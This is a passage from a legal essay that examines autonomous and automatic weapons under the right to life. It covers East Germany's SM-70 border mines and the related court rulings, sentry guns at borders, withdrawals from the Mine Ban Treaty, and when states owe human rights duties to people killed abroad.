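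A privacy violation could in principle make a killing arbitrary, because the Committee generally treats a killing that violates another Covenant right as arbitrary. But the violation would have to be closely connected to the killing. If police found a man through unlawful tracking and a drone then shot him, his family could argue that the tracking was part of the killing. They could hardly argue this if the only violation was that the drone's developers had copied strangers' photographs years earlier, although the strangers would have their own complaint.

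### Grounds for a ban and grounds for conditions

Only arguments that hold however well the weapons perform in tests support a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people. These include the dignity argument, the claim that article 6 requires a human decision, and the argument from the freedom to hold back. Each depends on a legal step that no international court has taken, so at present they are better reasons for states to adopt a new prohibition than proof that one already exists. The dignity argument is also less persuasive against a Taser drone, because its central premise concerns the taking of life.

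The discretion argument justifies a ban on leaving a weapon to patrol by itself for long periods. It justifies strict limits on time and place for a weapon that an officer activates against a danger she can see. Those limits would have to be permanent unless machines acquire real discretion.

Concerns about discrimination and privacy support conditions on the weapon's use rather than a ban, because a state could in theory meet those conditions. It would have to measure the weapon's errors for each group in realistic settings, show that no group would be worse off than with human officers, and obtain its data lawfully. A state that cannot do this may not use the weapon, even if article 6 contains no general ban.

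## Automatic force at borders

A state with a long border and too few guards has a reason to want weapons that fire by themselves. East Germany, or the German Democratic Republic (GDR), put such weapons on its border with West Germany. After German reunification, the European Court of Human Rights and the Human Rights Committee considered whether the resulting deaths were lawful.

### The devices on the inner-German border

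About two and a half million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and 1961. The government then built the Berlin Wall and mined the border between the two states. From 1970 it also fixed SM-70 fragmentation mines to the border fence. The Stasi Mediathek's *Anschauungsskizzen zu Aufbau und Funktionsweise der Splittermine SM-70*, a set of technical drawings from the files of East Germany's secret police, shows how they worked. Each mine had a funnel-shaped body that held explosive and metal splinters. A steel tube beneath it housed a switch attached to taut wires. If someone pushed against a wire or cut it, the change in tension closed an electric circuit and the mine exploded.

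The SM-70 was a tripwire mine that reacted to anything that moved its wires, including birds, deer and snow. Official documents called it a "self-firing device", and many people mistakenly believed that the fence had automatic guns, as the Geneva Academy points out. Mines still resemble modern systems closely enough that the US Defense Department's law of war manual calls them "rudimentary autonomous weapons".

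West German prosecutors counted 264 deaths at the border, including people shot by guards, and a private working group counted 938. In July 1974, a fragmentation mine fatally wounded Wolfgang Vogler, aged 25. Guards took 20 minutes to drag him out of the border zone, and he reached a hospital two hours later.

### Three rulings on the border regime

After reunification, German courts convicted several former East German leaders of killing people who tried to flee. Fritz Streletz and Heinz Kessler had sat on the National Defence Council, which set border policy. Their case concerned seven deaths, five from mines and two from guards' bullets. Together with Egon Krenz, a former head of state, they complained to the European Court that Germany had punished them for acts that were lawful at the time. The Court unanimously rejected the complaint in *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001).

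To reach that result, the Court had to decide whether the killings had been unlawful at the time. It held that the mines and "automatic-fire systems", because of their "automatic and indiscriminate effect", and the orders to "annihilate" people who crossed, had flagrantly infringed rights in East Germany's own constitution. They had also breached the Covenant, which East Germany had ratified in 1974. The Court then applied article 2 of the European Convention, on which the men had relied in their defence. It found that the killings had not protected anyone from violence or served to make a lawful arrest, and that the fugitives had not been rioting, since they only wanted to leave the country. The Court added that East Germany would be responsible under international law if it still existed.

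On the same day the Court decided *K.-H. W. v. Germany* (2001), which concerned a border guard aged 20. In February 1972 he and a colleague had shot Manfred Weylandt, who was trying to swim out of East Berlin. The Court repeated its finding about automatic devices, although none was involved, and held that even a private soldier could not blindly obey such orders. Unlike an SM-70, a guard could miss on purpose, and the German trial court had noted that this one could safely have disobeyed by firing into the water, where nobody could have traced the bullets.

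In *Klaus Dieter Baumgarten v. Germany* (2003), the former head of the border troops took his case to the Human Rights Committee while serving a sentence of six and a half years. Baumgarten offered the fullest defence of the mines, arguing that no rule of international law forbade them on a border between two sovereign states, and that this border also divided the two largest military alliances in history. He said the mines were there to stop an attack by NATO, and that high fences and warning signs kept people out, so anyone who climbed in had chosen the risk.

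Some of this was factually doubtful, since the SM-70s on the fence pointed into East German territory. East German law also regulated guns much more carefully than mines. A statute set out when guards could shoot and required them to preserve life where possible, but only service regulations and orders governed the mines. The Committee did not discuss the mines separately. It found that Germany had been entitled to convict Baumgarten because, even as a last resort, states may use lethal force only against a proportionate threat.

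These rulings have limits as precedents for autonomous weapons. All three concerned whether punishing the perpetrators was fair, so none of them decided a right-to-life complaint from a victim's family. The European Court also condemned the devices together with the orders to shoot, so it did not have to decide whether an automatic effect alone would make a weapon unlawful. The rulings are much firmer in holding that the deaths were unjustified because the fugitives threatened nobody.

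### Crossing a border is not a threat to life

Climbing a fence without permission does not in itself pose an imminent threat of death or serious injury, so the police standard does not allow lethal force in response. A weapon that fires because someone has crossed a line therefore violates the right to life, even if it identifies unlawful crossers perfectly and never hits a guard, a farmer or a deer. More accurate sensors would not fix this, because the instruction to fire on unlawful crossers is itself unlawful.

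The right to life limits the force a state may use against people entering a country as well as those leaving, though a government could object that the German cases were only about leaving. The Covenant gives everyone the right to leave any country, and East Germany's denial of that right to almost all its citizens weighed heavily with both the Court and the Committee. Foreigners have no general right to enter, but their right to life does not depend on a right to cross. The European Council on Refugees and Exiles (ECRE), an alliance of refugee organisations, made this point in its 2025 submission in *A.A.N. and Others v. Greece*. It cited the European Court's *Bişar* judgment, which allows states to use force to prevent illegal entry only when it is "absolutely necessary" and "strictly proportionate" in the specific circumstances.

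The Court has applied the same standard in cases from Cyprus, where a buffer zone under UN supervision has separated the two communities since 1974. Turkish or Turkish Cypriot forces killed a Greek Cypriot guard who had crossed the ceasefire line to greet his counterpart, and a demonstrator who had crossed it to climb a flagpole. The families of both men won their cases. The Geneva Academy concludes from these cases that a person's failure to obey a warning in a forbidden zone does not justify killing him, which also answers Baumgarten's point about warning signs.

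Two Turkish minefield cases fit this pattern less easily. In the first, *Paşa and Erkan Erol v. Turkey*, the army had mined land around a security post that villagers had used for grazing. Erkan Erol, aged nine, followed his sheep in and lost a leg. According to *Anti-Personnel Mines Case Decided by ECtHR* (2006), the European Court held that Turkey had violated the right to life by not keeping innocent civilians out. The army had put up a fence and signs, and the villagers knew about the mines, but the Court considered this clearly insufficient. It did not object to the army's use of mines to protect its post.

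The Court was more lenient in the second case, *Sarıhan v. Turkey*. A mine injured a 12-year-old shepherd who was playing with it in a fenced army minefield 150 metres from his village. The Court found no violation by five votes to two, reasoning that complete protection was impossible because people behave unpredictably. Strasbourg Observers' *Trivializing anti-personnel mines and ignoring childness* (2017), an academic commentary, criticised the ruling for ignoring that the victim was a child.

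The minefield cases leave a government some room to argue that it may protect a military post with automatic weapons if it fences them properly. The argument is weak for a national border, because the authorities know that people will try to cross despite warning signs. A fence that keeps out shepherds will not stop people fleeing a war, and the law protects their lives equally.

### Guns that fire only at attackers

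The SM-70 could not distinguish one person from another, or a person from a falling branch. A sentry gun that fires only at people who are shooting at border guards would be a different kind of weapon, because it would respond to a danger that can justify lethal force. The German rulings do not settle whether such a gun is lawful.

The risk to innocent people depends largely on whom the gun's profile counts as an attacker. A profile that covers anyone carrying a weapon is too broad, because smugglers, hunters and deserters also carry guns and may not intend to use them. Armed attacks are extremely rare on most borders in peacetime, while thousands of harmless people may cross. As in the festival example, this low base rate makes it more likely that a person the gun selects is harmless. A profile limited to people firing at a post would select far fewer innocent people.

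Distance usually gives border guards time to decide whether to fire. A man walking at 1.4 metres a second takes about 18 minutes to cover 1,500 metres, long enough for a soldier at a screen to look at him, warn him and send a patrol. The state would need a gun that fires without an operator only in a sudden attack when nobody could operate it, perhaps because the attackers had jammed the radio link. A guard under fire who switched on such a gun for a few minutes could reasonably claim self-defence. The state would find it much harder to justify leaving the gun on all year, because nobody would have judged that an attack was under way.

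### Tear gas and rubber bullets

The rule that lethal force requires a threat to life does not prohibit milder force against someone who merely crosses a border. Under *Bişar*, guards may physically stop a person from entering illegally. The automatic tear-gas system that Heyns described would not kill if it worked as intended, so a government that used it to guard a fence could distinguish it from the SM-70.

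The use of gas would still have to be necessary against each person. On most stretches of border it would not be, because guards could wait for the person to come down from the fence and arrest him. A sensor that detects only movement cannot tell whether a person is carrying a baby, has asthma, or is high enough up the fence for a fall to kill him. It also cannot recognise a refugee who wants to surrender to the guards and ask for asylum. An automatic loudspeaker or floodlight avoids these problems and would alert a patrol just as well.

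Rubber bullets are more dangerous, and at assemblies the Committee applies the same threshold to rubber-coated metal bullets as to firearms. That threshold should also apply at a border fence. If it does, a gun that fires rubber-coated metal bullets at anyone who crosses fails it for the same reason as a gun that fires ordinary ammunition.

### Korea, Gaza and Hebron

The best-known sentry guns stand in places where the law of war may apply, and people currently decide when most of them fire. South Korean models include the SGR-A1 and the Super aEgis II, which the company DoDaam built to find and track a moving target and warn it before shooting. The original version of the Super aEgis II could fire by itself. Customers objected, so an operator now has to unlock the gun, although the company's engineers described this as temporary, according to the Geneva Academy.

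Supporters of automatic guns regard the Korean Demilitarized Zone as the ideal place for them because civilians are not supposed to be there. Even there, a person who crosses is not always an enemy, although an engineer at Samsung, which worked on the SGR-A1, said that "when you cross the line, you're automatically an enemy". In 2015 a North Korean soldier walked across to defect, and he would have matched any profile of an enemy in uniform.

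The law of war is also unlikely to govern the shooting. No peace treaty followed the 1953 Korean armistice, but the law of war depends on actual fighting, which has been rare in Korea for decades. Cyprus also has a ceasefire without a peace settlement, and the European Court of Human Rights applied ordinary human rights standards to killings there. The better view is that the police standard protects a lone person who crosses the Korean line in a quiet period. If North Korea invaded, South Korean forces could use the guns against its soldiers under the law of war.

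A sentry gun might also kill a foreign soldier on a peaceful border. Most scholars think that any use of armed force between states can start an armed conflict. The Geneva Academy argues that a machine cannot start one alone, because no person has decided to wage war, and that human rights law therefore still governs the shooting. This view sensibly protects the victims, but the other state's army might retaliate before the legal question is settled.

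In the 2000s, Israel installed remotely controlled machine guns, called "Sees-Fires", along the Gaza fence. One writer described the eventual aim as a "closed-loop" system with no human involvement. The Geneva Academy recorded in 2017 that a soldier had to check the target through the gun's own cameras before pulling the trigger. But B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights group, suspected that soldiers were allowed to fire at anyone who entered certain areas near the fence, which were neither fenced off nor clearly marked. If so, the operator gave people very little protection, because a soldier who shoots everyone in a zone distinguishes between them no more than a tripwire would.

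War changes the legal position more at Gaza than in Korea. During the fighting that began in October 2023, Israeli forces could lawfully attack Hamas fighters near the fence without waiting for an imminent threat. They could not attack a farmer there, because both human rights law and the law of armed conflict protect him. The Geneva Academy argues that even during a war, police rules still govern a gun switched on to control a border rather than to fight an enemy. That distinction may be hard to apply, because an army is likely to want the same gun for both purposes. Israel could also object that it owes no human rights duties to people on the far side of the fence.

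At the Hebron checkpoint, too, a remote soldier gives the order to fire. The law of war applies because Israel occupies the West Bank, but that law also makes an occupying army responsible for public order. Controlling a crowd at a checkpoint is police work, so the police standard should govern it. If software took over the decision to fire, that standard would still apply despite the occupation.

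### Mines against an invasion

The 1997 Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, also called the Ottawa Convention, prohibits mines that explode when a person touches or approaches them, in peace as well as in war. It would have outlawed the SM-70. It does not cover a mine that a soldier sets off by hand after seeing who is there, so a treaty already makes a weapon's legality depend on whether an operator or the victim triggers it.

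In 2025 five countries that border Russia decided to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal in March, and Finland announced its own plan two weeks later. They argued that the military threat from Russia and its ally Belarus had grown sharply since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia never joined the treaty and has used mines extensively in Ukraine, so the five governments did not want to give up a weapon that their likely enemy has. Norway, which also borders Russia, remained a member.

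Withdrawal takes effect six months after formal notice. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, but it is at war, and the treaty does not let a state withdraw during an armed conflict.

The five states may now make, buy and store these mines, and storing them violates nobody's rights. They remain bound by an older protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which requires fences, markings and guards around long-lasting minefields. If they lay mines only after an invasion has begun, the law of war will govern most of what follows.

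The human rights problem would arise if one of them mined its border during a crisis, before any fighting. Like Baumgarten, it would argue that the mines were behind fences and meant for an invading army. It could argue this more honestly than he did, because these states are not trying to imprison their own citizens. The Turkish cases also suggest that the European Court accepts a genuine military purpose. But migrants have been crossing from Belarus into Poland, Lithuania and Latvia in large numbers since 2021, often through forests at night. A government that mined those forests would know that unarmed people were likely to walk into them. It would have to keep them out effectively, as Turkey failed to do in Erkan Erol's case. If it could not, the right to life would require it to leave the mines in storage or use ones that a soldier sets off.

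## Whom a state must protect outside its territory

A government that has killed someone abroad can argue that it owed that person no duties under a human rights treaty. If this is right, the treaty did not protect the victim, however unnecessary the killing was.

In a human rights treaty, jurisdiction is the relation between a state and a person that makes the state owe that person rights. (Elsewhere in law, the word can mean a court's power to hear a case.) A state has jurisdiction over almost everyone on its own territory. Lawyers disagree about its jurisdiction over people elsewhere, and armed drones make the disagreement more important because they let a state kill in a place where it has no soldiers and governs nobody.

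### Two readings of article 2(1)

Article 2(1) of the Covenant obliges each state to respect and ensure the rights of all individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States reads the "and" literally, as requiring a person to meet both conditions. On that reading, it owes no Covenant obligations to a person its drones kill in Yemen.

The treaty's history gives this reading some support. In 1950 Eleanor Roosevelt, who represented the United States in the negotiations, asked for the words "within its territory" because her government did not want a duty to secure Covenant rights in countries its troops occupied, such as Germany and Japan. Later proposals to delete the words failed. The US government told the Human Rights Committee in 1995 that the Covenant did not apply abroad. Harold Koh, then the State Department's chief lawyer, concluded in a 2010 memorandum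 that neither the text nor the history required this reading, but the government kept its position, which the Committee again regretted in 2023.

The Committee had rejected the literal reading in *López Burgos v. Uruguay* (1981). Uruguayan agents seized Sergio López Burgos, a trade unionist, in Buenos Aires in July 1976, held him there and then took him to Uruguay. The Committee said that "jurisdiction" refers to the relationship between the person and the state, wherever the violation happens, and that it would be "unconscionable" to let a state do on another state's territory what it may not do on its own. One member, Christian Tomuschat, added that the drafters had wanted to spare states duties they could not carry out abroad, and had never meant to leave them free to attack their own citizens there.

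The International Court of Justice took the same view in its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall. It accepted that the words of article 2(1) could be read either way, and relied instead on the Covenant's purpose, the Committee's consistent practice and the drafting record. The Court thought the drafters had only wanted to stop people living abroad from holding their home state responsible for rights that their country of residence should provide. It concluded that the Covenant covers what a state does "in the exercise of its jurisdiction outside its own territory", and applied it to Israel's conduct in the occupied territory.

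Article 12 of the Covenant also fits badly with the American reading, because it protects a person's right to enter his own country, a right people need mainly when they are outside it.

Roosevelt's concern was narrower than the position her government later took. Guaranteeing every Covenant right in occupied Germany would have required laws, courts and police, but a duty not to kill people arbitrarily requires none of these. Koh proposed a reading that fits this difference, under which a state must *ensure* rights only to people on its territory and subject to its jurisdiction, but must *respect* them wherever it has effective control over a person or situation. That seems a better account of the text than the official American one, though it leaves the meaning of "effective control" unsettled.

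### Control of territory, control of a person, and impact

Under the test of territorial control, a state owes human rights obligations to everyone in an area that it effectively controls, whether or not its presence there is lawful. If an occupying army flies an armed drone over a town it runs, the people below are within its jurisdiction. Flying the same drone over a country that has its own government does not meet the test, because the flight gives the state no power to run anything on the ground.

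Under the personal control test, a state owes rights to anyone its agents control, wherever that person is. López Burgos is the clearest example, because his captors held him in custody. Killing someone from a distance is harder to classify, since the person who fires decides whether the victim lives but has no other power over them.

The impact test goes further. The UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment 36 (paragraph 63) defines the people subject to a state's jurisdiction as those "over whose enjoyment of the right to life it exercises power or effective control". They include people outside any territory the state controls, if its military or other activities affect their right to life "in a direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". As CGLJ Resource Hub's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) points out, the usual test had been whether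 a state controlled the person, rather than the person's enjoyment of the right. A state that fires a missile at someone plainly controls that person's enjoyment of the right to life.

According to the UN Human Rights Committee's record of the discussion, a draft of the paragraph covered people whom a state affected in a "[direct,] significant and foreseeable manner", with "direct" still in square brackets. The final text drops "significant", keeps "direct" and adds "reasonably". Dropping "significant" makes no difference for killings. "Direct" is the main limit on the test, and the Committee did not define it.

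Under paragraph 22 of the same comment, states must take measures to ensure that activities taking place even partly on their territory respect the right to life of people outside it, if the effect on them is direct and reasonably foreseeable. A decision under the African Charter, in the case-law database of the African human rights institute IHRDA, uses almost the same words.

The Committee considered the idea in 2020 in two complaints about one shipwreck. On 11 October 2013 a boat carrying some 400 people from Libya sank in the Mediterranean, in the zone where Malta was responsible for rescues, and more than 200 of them died. The people on board had first called the Italian rescue centre, which referred them to Malta. An Italian navy ship was about an hour away.

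In *A.S. v. Malta* the Committee held that Malta had jurisdiction because it was responsible for the rescue zone and had agreed to coordinate the rescue. It nevertheless dismissed the complaint because the relatives had not gone to the Maltese courts first. In *A.S. v. Italy* it found that the calls, the nearby ship and Italy's duties under the law of the sea had created a "special relationship of dependency" between Italy and the people on the boat. It therefore held that Italy had violated the right to life by responding too slowly.

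Yuval Shany, Christof Heyns and Photini Pazartzis dissented in the Italian case. Shany had drafted paragraph 63, and he and Heyns had publicly explained it. The dissenters thought that the majority had confused people whom Italy could have brought under its control with people who were already under it. Their disagreement with the majority was about a failure to help. If a state fires at a boat, there is no need to find a relationship of dependency, because the state itself causes any deaths.

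### Killings at a distance in the European and American systems

The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which monitors human rights in the Americas, considered a killing from a distance in *Alejandre v. Cuba* (1999). On 24 February 1996 a Cuban fighter jet shot down two unarmed civilian planes belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, a group of Cuban exiles in Miami, killing all four men on board. The Commission found that the planes were in international airspace, outside any territory Cuba controlled, and that nobody had captured the men. It still held that Cuban agents had placed them under their authority and that Cuba had violated their right to life. On this view, aiming a missile at someone is enough to bring them under a state's authority.

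The European Court of Human Rights took the opposite view two years later in *Banković and Others v. Belgium and Others*. In April 1999 NATO killed 16 people when it bombed the Serbian state broadcaster in Belgrade. Relatives and a survivor brought a case against the 17 NATO members that were parties to the European Convention. The Court unanimously declared the case inadmissible. It said that jurisdiction is essentially territorial, with exceptions such as effective control of an area, and rejected the argument that a state has jurisdiction over anyone its acts harm. It also thought that a state could not owe people abroad only some Convention rights. The decision gave a state that wanted to avoid the Convention a reason to bomb a suspect rather than arrest him.

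The Court retreated from parts of this in *Al-Skeini and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2011), which concerned six Iraqi civilians who died during the British occupation of Basra. The British government accepted jurisdiction only over Baha Mousa, who had died in a British detention facility. The Court held that all six, including a woman shot during a firefight, had been within British jurisdiction because Britain had taken over maintaining security in the region, which is normally a government's job. It also accepted that a state may owe people abroad only the rights relevant to their situation. Shooting someone abroad could now create jurisdiction, but the Court had linked this to the state's exercise of public powers on the ground, and a state that only sends drones does not exercise such powers.

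In 2015 George Leggatt, a judge in London, reasoned that killing a person is the ultimate form of physical control over him, so the European Convention on Human Rights had to apply whenever a state's agents deliberately killed someone abroad. The Court of Appeal disagreed the following year and said that any such extension was a matter for the European Court of Human Rights.

The European Court first took a narrower view in *Georgia v. Russia (II)*, a January 2021 decision on the five-day war of August 2008. The Court held that Russia had no jurisdiction over people killed during the active fighting, because in a "context of chaos" neither side controlled the area or the individuals in it. According to Strasbourg Observers (2025), it remarked that the law of war "predominantly regulated" such situations. It distinguished its earlier cases, which it said involved isolated and specific acts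 with an element of proximity.

In *Carter v. Russia*, decided that September, this distinction helped the victim's family because he had died in a planned killing of one man, not in the chaos of battle. Two men had poisoned Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer, with radioactive polonium in London in 2006. The Court found that they had acted for Russia and had physical power over his life, which brought him within Russian jurisdiction although Russia controlled no territory there. Together, the two judgments produced an odd result, since a state had to answer for poisoning one person but not for shelling a town during a battle.

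The Court narrowed the gap in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* on 9 July 2025. Russia had attacked places far beyond the areas it held, and in 2014 a missile had brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17. ULAG, a Ukrainian legal organisation, notes that the Georgian precedent could have undermined Russia's responsibility for attacks after the 2022 invasion. France and the United Kingdom intervened in the case and urged the Court to follow that precedent. Khachatryan (2025), in *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, reports that the United Kingdom warned that the Court could end up reviewing battlefield decisions without limit. The Court instead found that "extensive, strategically planned military attacks" were not chaotic. It held that Russia, by launching them, had assumed a degree of responsibility for the people they affected, and so had authority and control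 over them.

Khachatryan may be too optimistic in thinking that this closes the loophole. In *Storimans-Verhulst and Others v. Russia* (October 2025), which concerned a journalist who died in the 2008 war, a seven-judge chamber of the European Court of Human Rights followed the Georgian precedent. It found that Russia did not have jurisdiction during the five days of fighting, although it held that Russia should have investigated the death properly.

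The 2025 judgment also concerned a large-scale military campaign on the territory of another state in the Convention system, and *Carter* concerned a killing in one. The Court stressed in *Carter* that such killings undermine that system. It has not yet said whether a single planned strike in Yemen or Somalia, which are outside the system, would bring the person targeted within the attacking state's jurisdiction.

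### The case for the impact test and the case against it

Shany set out the main argument for the impact test in academic work in 2013, five years before the Committee adopted its wording. He argues that because human rights belong to everyone, whether a state owes them to a particular person should depend on how much power it has over that person in practice, or on a special legal relationship between them. A border is a poor guide to either. In an interview with Just Security, Heyns and Shany said that the Committee was adding to the European Court's tests, rather than rejecting them, by including situations in which a state's activities directly and foreseeably affect a person's ability to enjoy the right to life.

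The international lawyer Marko Milanovic reaches a similar result for killings by different reasoning. He separates two duties of a state: to protect people from others, and not to violate their rights itself. A state can perform the first duty only where it controls an area, but it always controls its own soldiers, so he sees no reason to limit the second duty to any territory. This has an advantage over the impact test, because a court would not have to measure effects and would only have to ask whether the state's agents did the killing.

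Critics object that the impact test has no clear limit, since trade sanctions, greenhouse gas emissions and arms sales can all lead to foreseeable deaths abroad. They also find it circular, because a state would have jurisdiction over a person simply because it could violate his rights, and the word "jurisdiction" in the treaty would then exclude almost nobody. The European Court expressed a similar worry in *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), a complaint about climate change. It said that jurisdiction abroad generally requires control over the person and not just over his interests, but it made an exception for cases in which state agents intentionally take a life.

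Governments have not accepted the test either. The United States and several other countries objected to the wording while the Committee was drafting it, and the British and French arguments in 2025 show that some European governments are reluctant to be answerable for strikes abroad. This resistance matters more than it would against a settled rule such as necessity.

These objections are strong only against a wide version of the test. A state that fires a missile at a man affects his life as directly as anyone can, and treating him as outside its jurisdiction defeats the purpose of protecting life. It also gives the state a reason to kill him when it might have captured him. The objections are stronger when other people's decisions intervene between the state's act and the death.

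### Helping another state's drones: the Ramstein judgment

A state can also help to kill someone abroad without firing anything. A satellite relay station at Ramstein, an American air base in south-western Germany, passes data between pilots in the United States and drones over Yemen. The pilots could not control the drones directly because of the earth's curvature (GPIL, *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use*, 2021). According to Frau and Brunner's *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein* (2026), US forces told the German defence ministry in 2010 and 2011 that they would use the station for armed drones, among other things, and Germany did not object.

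In August 2012 an American drone killed relatives of the bin Ali Jaber family in Yemen. Family members sued Germany in 2014 to make it stop the United States from using Ramstein for such strikes. They lost in Cologne, but in 2019 an appeal court in Münster ordered the government to satisfy itself that American strikes through Ramstein complied with international law. The Federal Administrative Court overturned that order in 2020. According to *No responsibility, no consequences*, a statement by the human rights organisation ECCHR criticising the outcome, the judges considered Germany's diplomatic efforts sufficient.

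On 15 July 2025, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court interpreted the right to life in Germany's constitution, rather than the Covenant, as imposing a duty to work for compliance with the international law that protects life. The duty can extend to foreigners abroad whom another state endangers if there is a "sufficient connection" to German state authority and "a serious danger of systematic violation" of international law, in the Associated Press's translation.

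Frau and Brunner read the judgment as finding the connection, because the relay station played a central part in the strikes and was deliberately located on German soil. osna.fm's *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge* reports instead that the Court left Germany's responsibility open. Either way, the family lost because they did not establish the danger of systematic violations. The judges required weighty evidence that violations were likely to occur systematically, and treated past violations only as an indication of that. They also had to give considerable weight to the German government's legal view if it was defensible. They found that the American interpretation of the law of war was defensible and that the strikes stayed within it.

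The General Comment sets a stricter standard for host states than the German test does. Under paragraph 22, Germany would have to take appropriate measures against any strike run partly from its soil that arbitrarily killed people, even if there were no systematic pattern of such strikes. The German test has the advantage that a court with power over the German government has adopted it.

Autonomy could weaken the connection the family relied on. Ramstein mattered because pilots needed a real-time link to the drone, and a drone that selects its own targets may not need one. A host state's contribution might then be a runway, or computers on which another state trains the targeting software. A German court would have to decide whether that was still, in the Constitutional Court's words, a specific contribution of some weight.

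### Four killings

The table applies the tests to four deaths outside the territory of the state whose duty is in question. In the case of the exported weapon, that state is the seller.

| | US reading of the Covenant | Control of territory | Control of a person | Impact test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drone picks its own target in a country where the state has no troops | No duty | No duty | Probably a duty in the Americas, unsettled in Europe | Duty |
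| A border gun hits someone across the line | No duty | No duty | Probably a duty | Duty |
| A drone strikes a boat on the high seas | No duty | No duty | Probably a duty in the Americas, unsettled in Europe | Duty |
| A buyer uses an exported system | No duty | No duty | No duty | Probably no duty, unless the seller keeps a role |

Suppose a state sends a drone over a foreign province for a week, with instructions to attack anyone who fires a rocket, and it kills a farmer carrying an irrigation pipe. In *Alejandre*, Cuban agents placed men under their authority by attacking them, and a state's agents arguably do the same when they launch a weapon that attacks without further orders. In Europe, whether the state had to protect the farmer depends on which precedent a court follows. The state planned the patrol carefully, as Russia planned its attacks, but one drone is not an extensive campaign.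 The strike is also little like the Litvinenko poisoning, because nobody had the farmer in mind. Under the impact test, the state owes him the right to life, and the lawfulness of the strike depends on whether the police standard or the law of war applies.

A state's agent can stand inside its territory and shoot someone outside it. In 2010 a US border agent in El Paso shot and killed Sergio Hernández, a 15-year-old on the Mexican side of the border. The US Supreme Court rejected his parents' claim for damages in 2020 on grounds of US law, without deciding whether any human rights treaty protected him.

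During a 1996 protest in Cyprus, Turkish or Turkish Cypriot forces shot Georgia Andreou, who was standing outside the buffer zone on ground that Turkey did not control. In *Andreou v. Turkey*, the European Court held that she was within Turkey's jurisdiction because the forces had opened fire on the crowd from close range, which was the direct and immediate cause of her injury. The same reasoning seems to cover a sentry gun that hits someone just over the line. A government could argue that 1,500 metres is not close range, but distance does not matter under the impact test, and a rule that protected people less the further a gun could shoot would make little sense.

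No state has territory on the high seas, so territorial tests protect only people on the attacking state's own ships and aircraft. Since September 2025, the United States has been attacking boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it accuses of carrying drugs. The closest precedent is *Alejandre*, which concerned an attack by Cuba in international airspace. Like the United States, Cuba had not joined the American Convention, so the Commission applied the American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man, which it also applies to the United States.

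The European Court held in *Medvedyev and Others v. France* (2010) that France had jurisdiction over the crew of a foreign ship that its navy boarded and brought to port. A drone that sinks a boat does not take control of it in that way, but the state may owe a separate duty to any survivors. Paragraph 63 of the Human Rights Committee's General Comment 36 requires states to protect people in distress at sea in accordance with their rescue obligations. After *A.S. v. Italy*, a state that knows where the survivors are and has a ship nearby could hardly deny a relationship with them. That duty is harder to perform if the state uses an autonomous drone that cannot pick survivors up or report that they need help.

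When one state sells an autonomous weapon to another, the buyer's duty to the people it is used against is usually clear, since a police force that uses the weapon at home acts on its own territory. The seller's duty to those people is unclear. The Committee says that states must consider the right to life when they sell weapons, and that international law forbids them to assist violations by others. These duties concern the sale and the assistance, and do not necessarily place the eventual victim within the seller's jurisdiction.

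A Palestinian in Gaza went to court in Germany to challenge export licences for parts of tank transmissions bound for Israel. Israeli air strikes had killed his wife, his daughter, his father and three brothers. In September 2025 the higher administrative court in Hesse held that the licences affected him at most indirectly. According to a summary by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2026), the Hesse court reasoned that any harm would depend on later acts and decisions by other legal persons. The Constitutional Court rejected his complaint in February 2026 because he had not sufficiently shown that the lower courts had violated his rights.

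Völkerrechtsblog's *The Illusion of Compliance* (2026) criticises the decision for demanding proof that a victim could obtain only with confidential information from the Israeli military. ECCHR's *German Federal Constitutional Court dismisses constitutional complaint against arms exports to Israel* (2026) adds that a duty nobody can enforce gives people little protection. In February 2025, the European Court had also refused to order Germany and Britain to halt arms exports to Israel while it considered a complaint.

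An autonomous weapon comes with software that recognises targets, and the seller's engineers may have decided what counts as one, whereas the supplier of a tank's gearbox has no influence on whom the crew shoots. If the seller also updates the software, hosts it on its own servers or adjusts the target profile during use, its contribution is much more closely connected to a death than the gearbox supplier's. A state that did this through its own officials would have difficulty calling the impact indirect. If a private company did it, the state's duty would be to regulate the company.

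### Foreseeing a death when the machine chose the victim

A death can be foreseeable even when the victim's identity is not, so a state cannot avoid the impact test by arguing that no one can reasonably foresee whom an autonomous weapon will kill. Someone who throws a grenade into a crowd cannot name the people it will hit, but their deaths are foreseeable. The European Court held Turkey responsible when Erkan Erol followed his sheep into a minefield, although the Turkish army did not know that he would.

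Foreseeability also depends on whether a court looks at one patrol or at the whole programme. Suppose a drone has one chance in 1,000 of killing a harmless person on each patrol. Over 1,000 patrols, if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such death is about 63% (1 − 0.999^1000). A government that has approved the programme cannot reasonably call such a death a surprise, and it should not escape the duty because the patrol looked safe when it began.

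The case is harder when the software responds to something no tester anticipated, such as a wedding party firing into the air in a region where the drone had previously encountered only gunmen. But "reasonably" covers what a careful state would have found out, and a state that sends armed software to a place without studying local customs has not been careful. A state that argues the weapon's behaviour was unpredictable comes close to admitting that it deployed the weapon without the proof that paragraph 65 calls for.

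The drone's selection of its target does not make the death indirect either. The court in Hesse relied on later decisions by other legal persons, and a drone is not a legal person. Nobody else makes a decision between the officer's launch of the drone and the man's death. The case would be different if hackers took over the drone and aimed it at a crowd, because people outside the state would then have chosen the victims. The state could still have failed to secure the weapon, but the victims' families would find it much harder to show that the launch had directly affected the dead.

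The older test of control over a person is harder to apply to autonomous weapons. In *Carter*, two men set out to kill someone they knew, and the European Court could say that they had power over his life. When software finds the victim, no agent of the state has him in view. A court could reply that the state gained the power to kill him by placing an armed machine above him, and that leaving the choice to software did not reduce that power. This reply is sensible, but it comes very close to the impact test because it depends on what the state's weapon could do to the victim, not on any control its agents had over him.

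## Counterterrorism strikes and the line between policing and war

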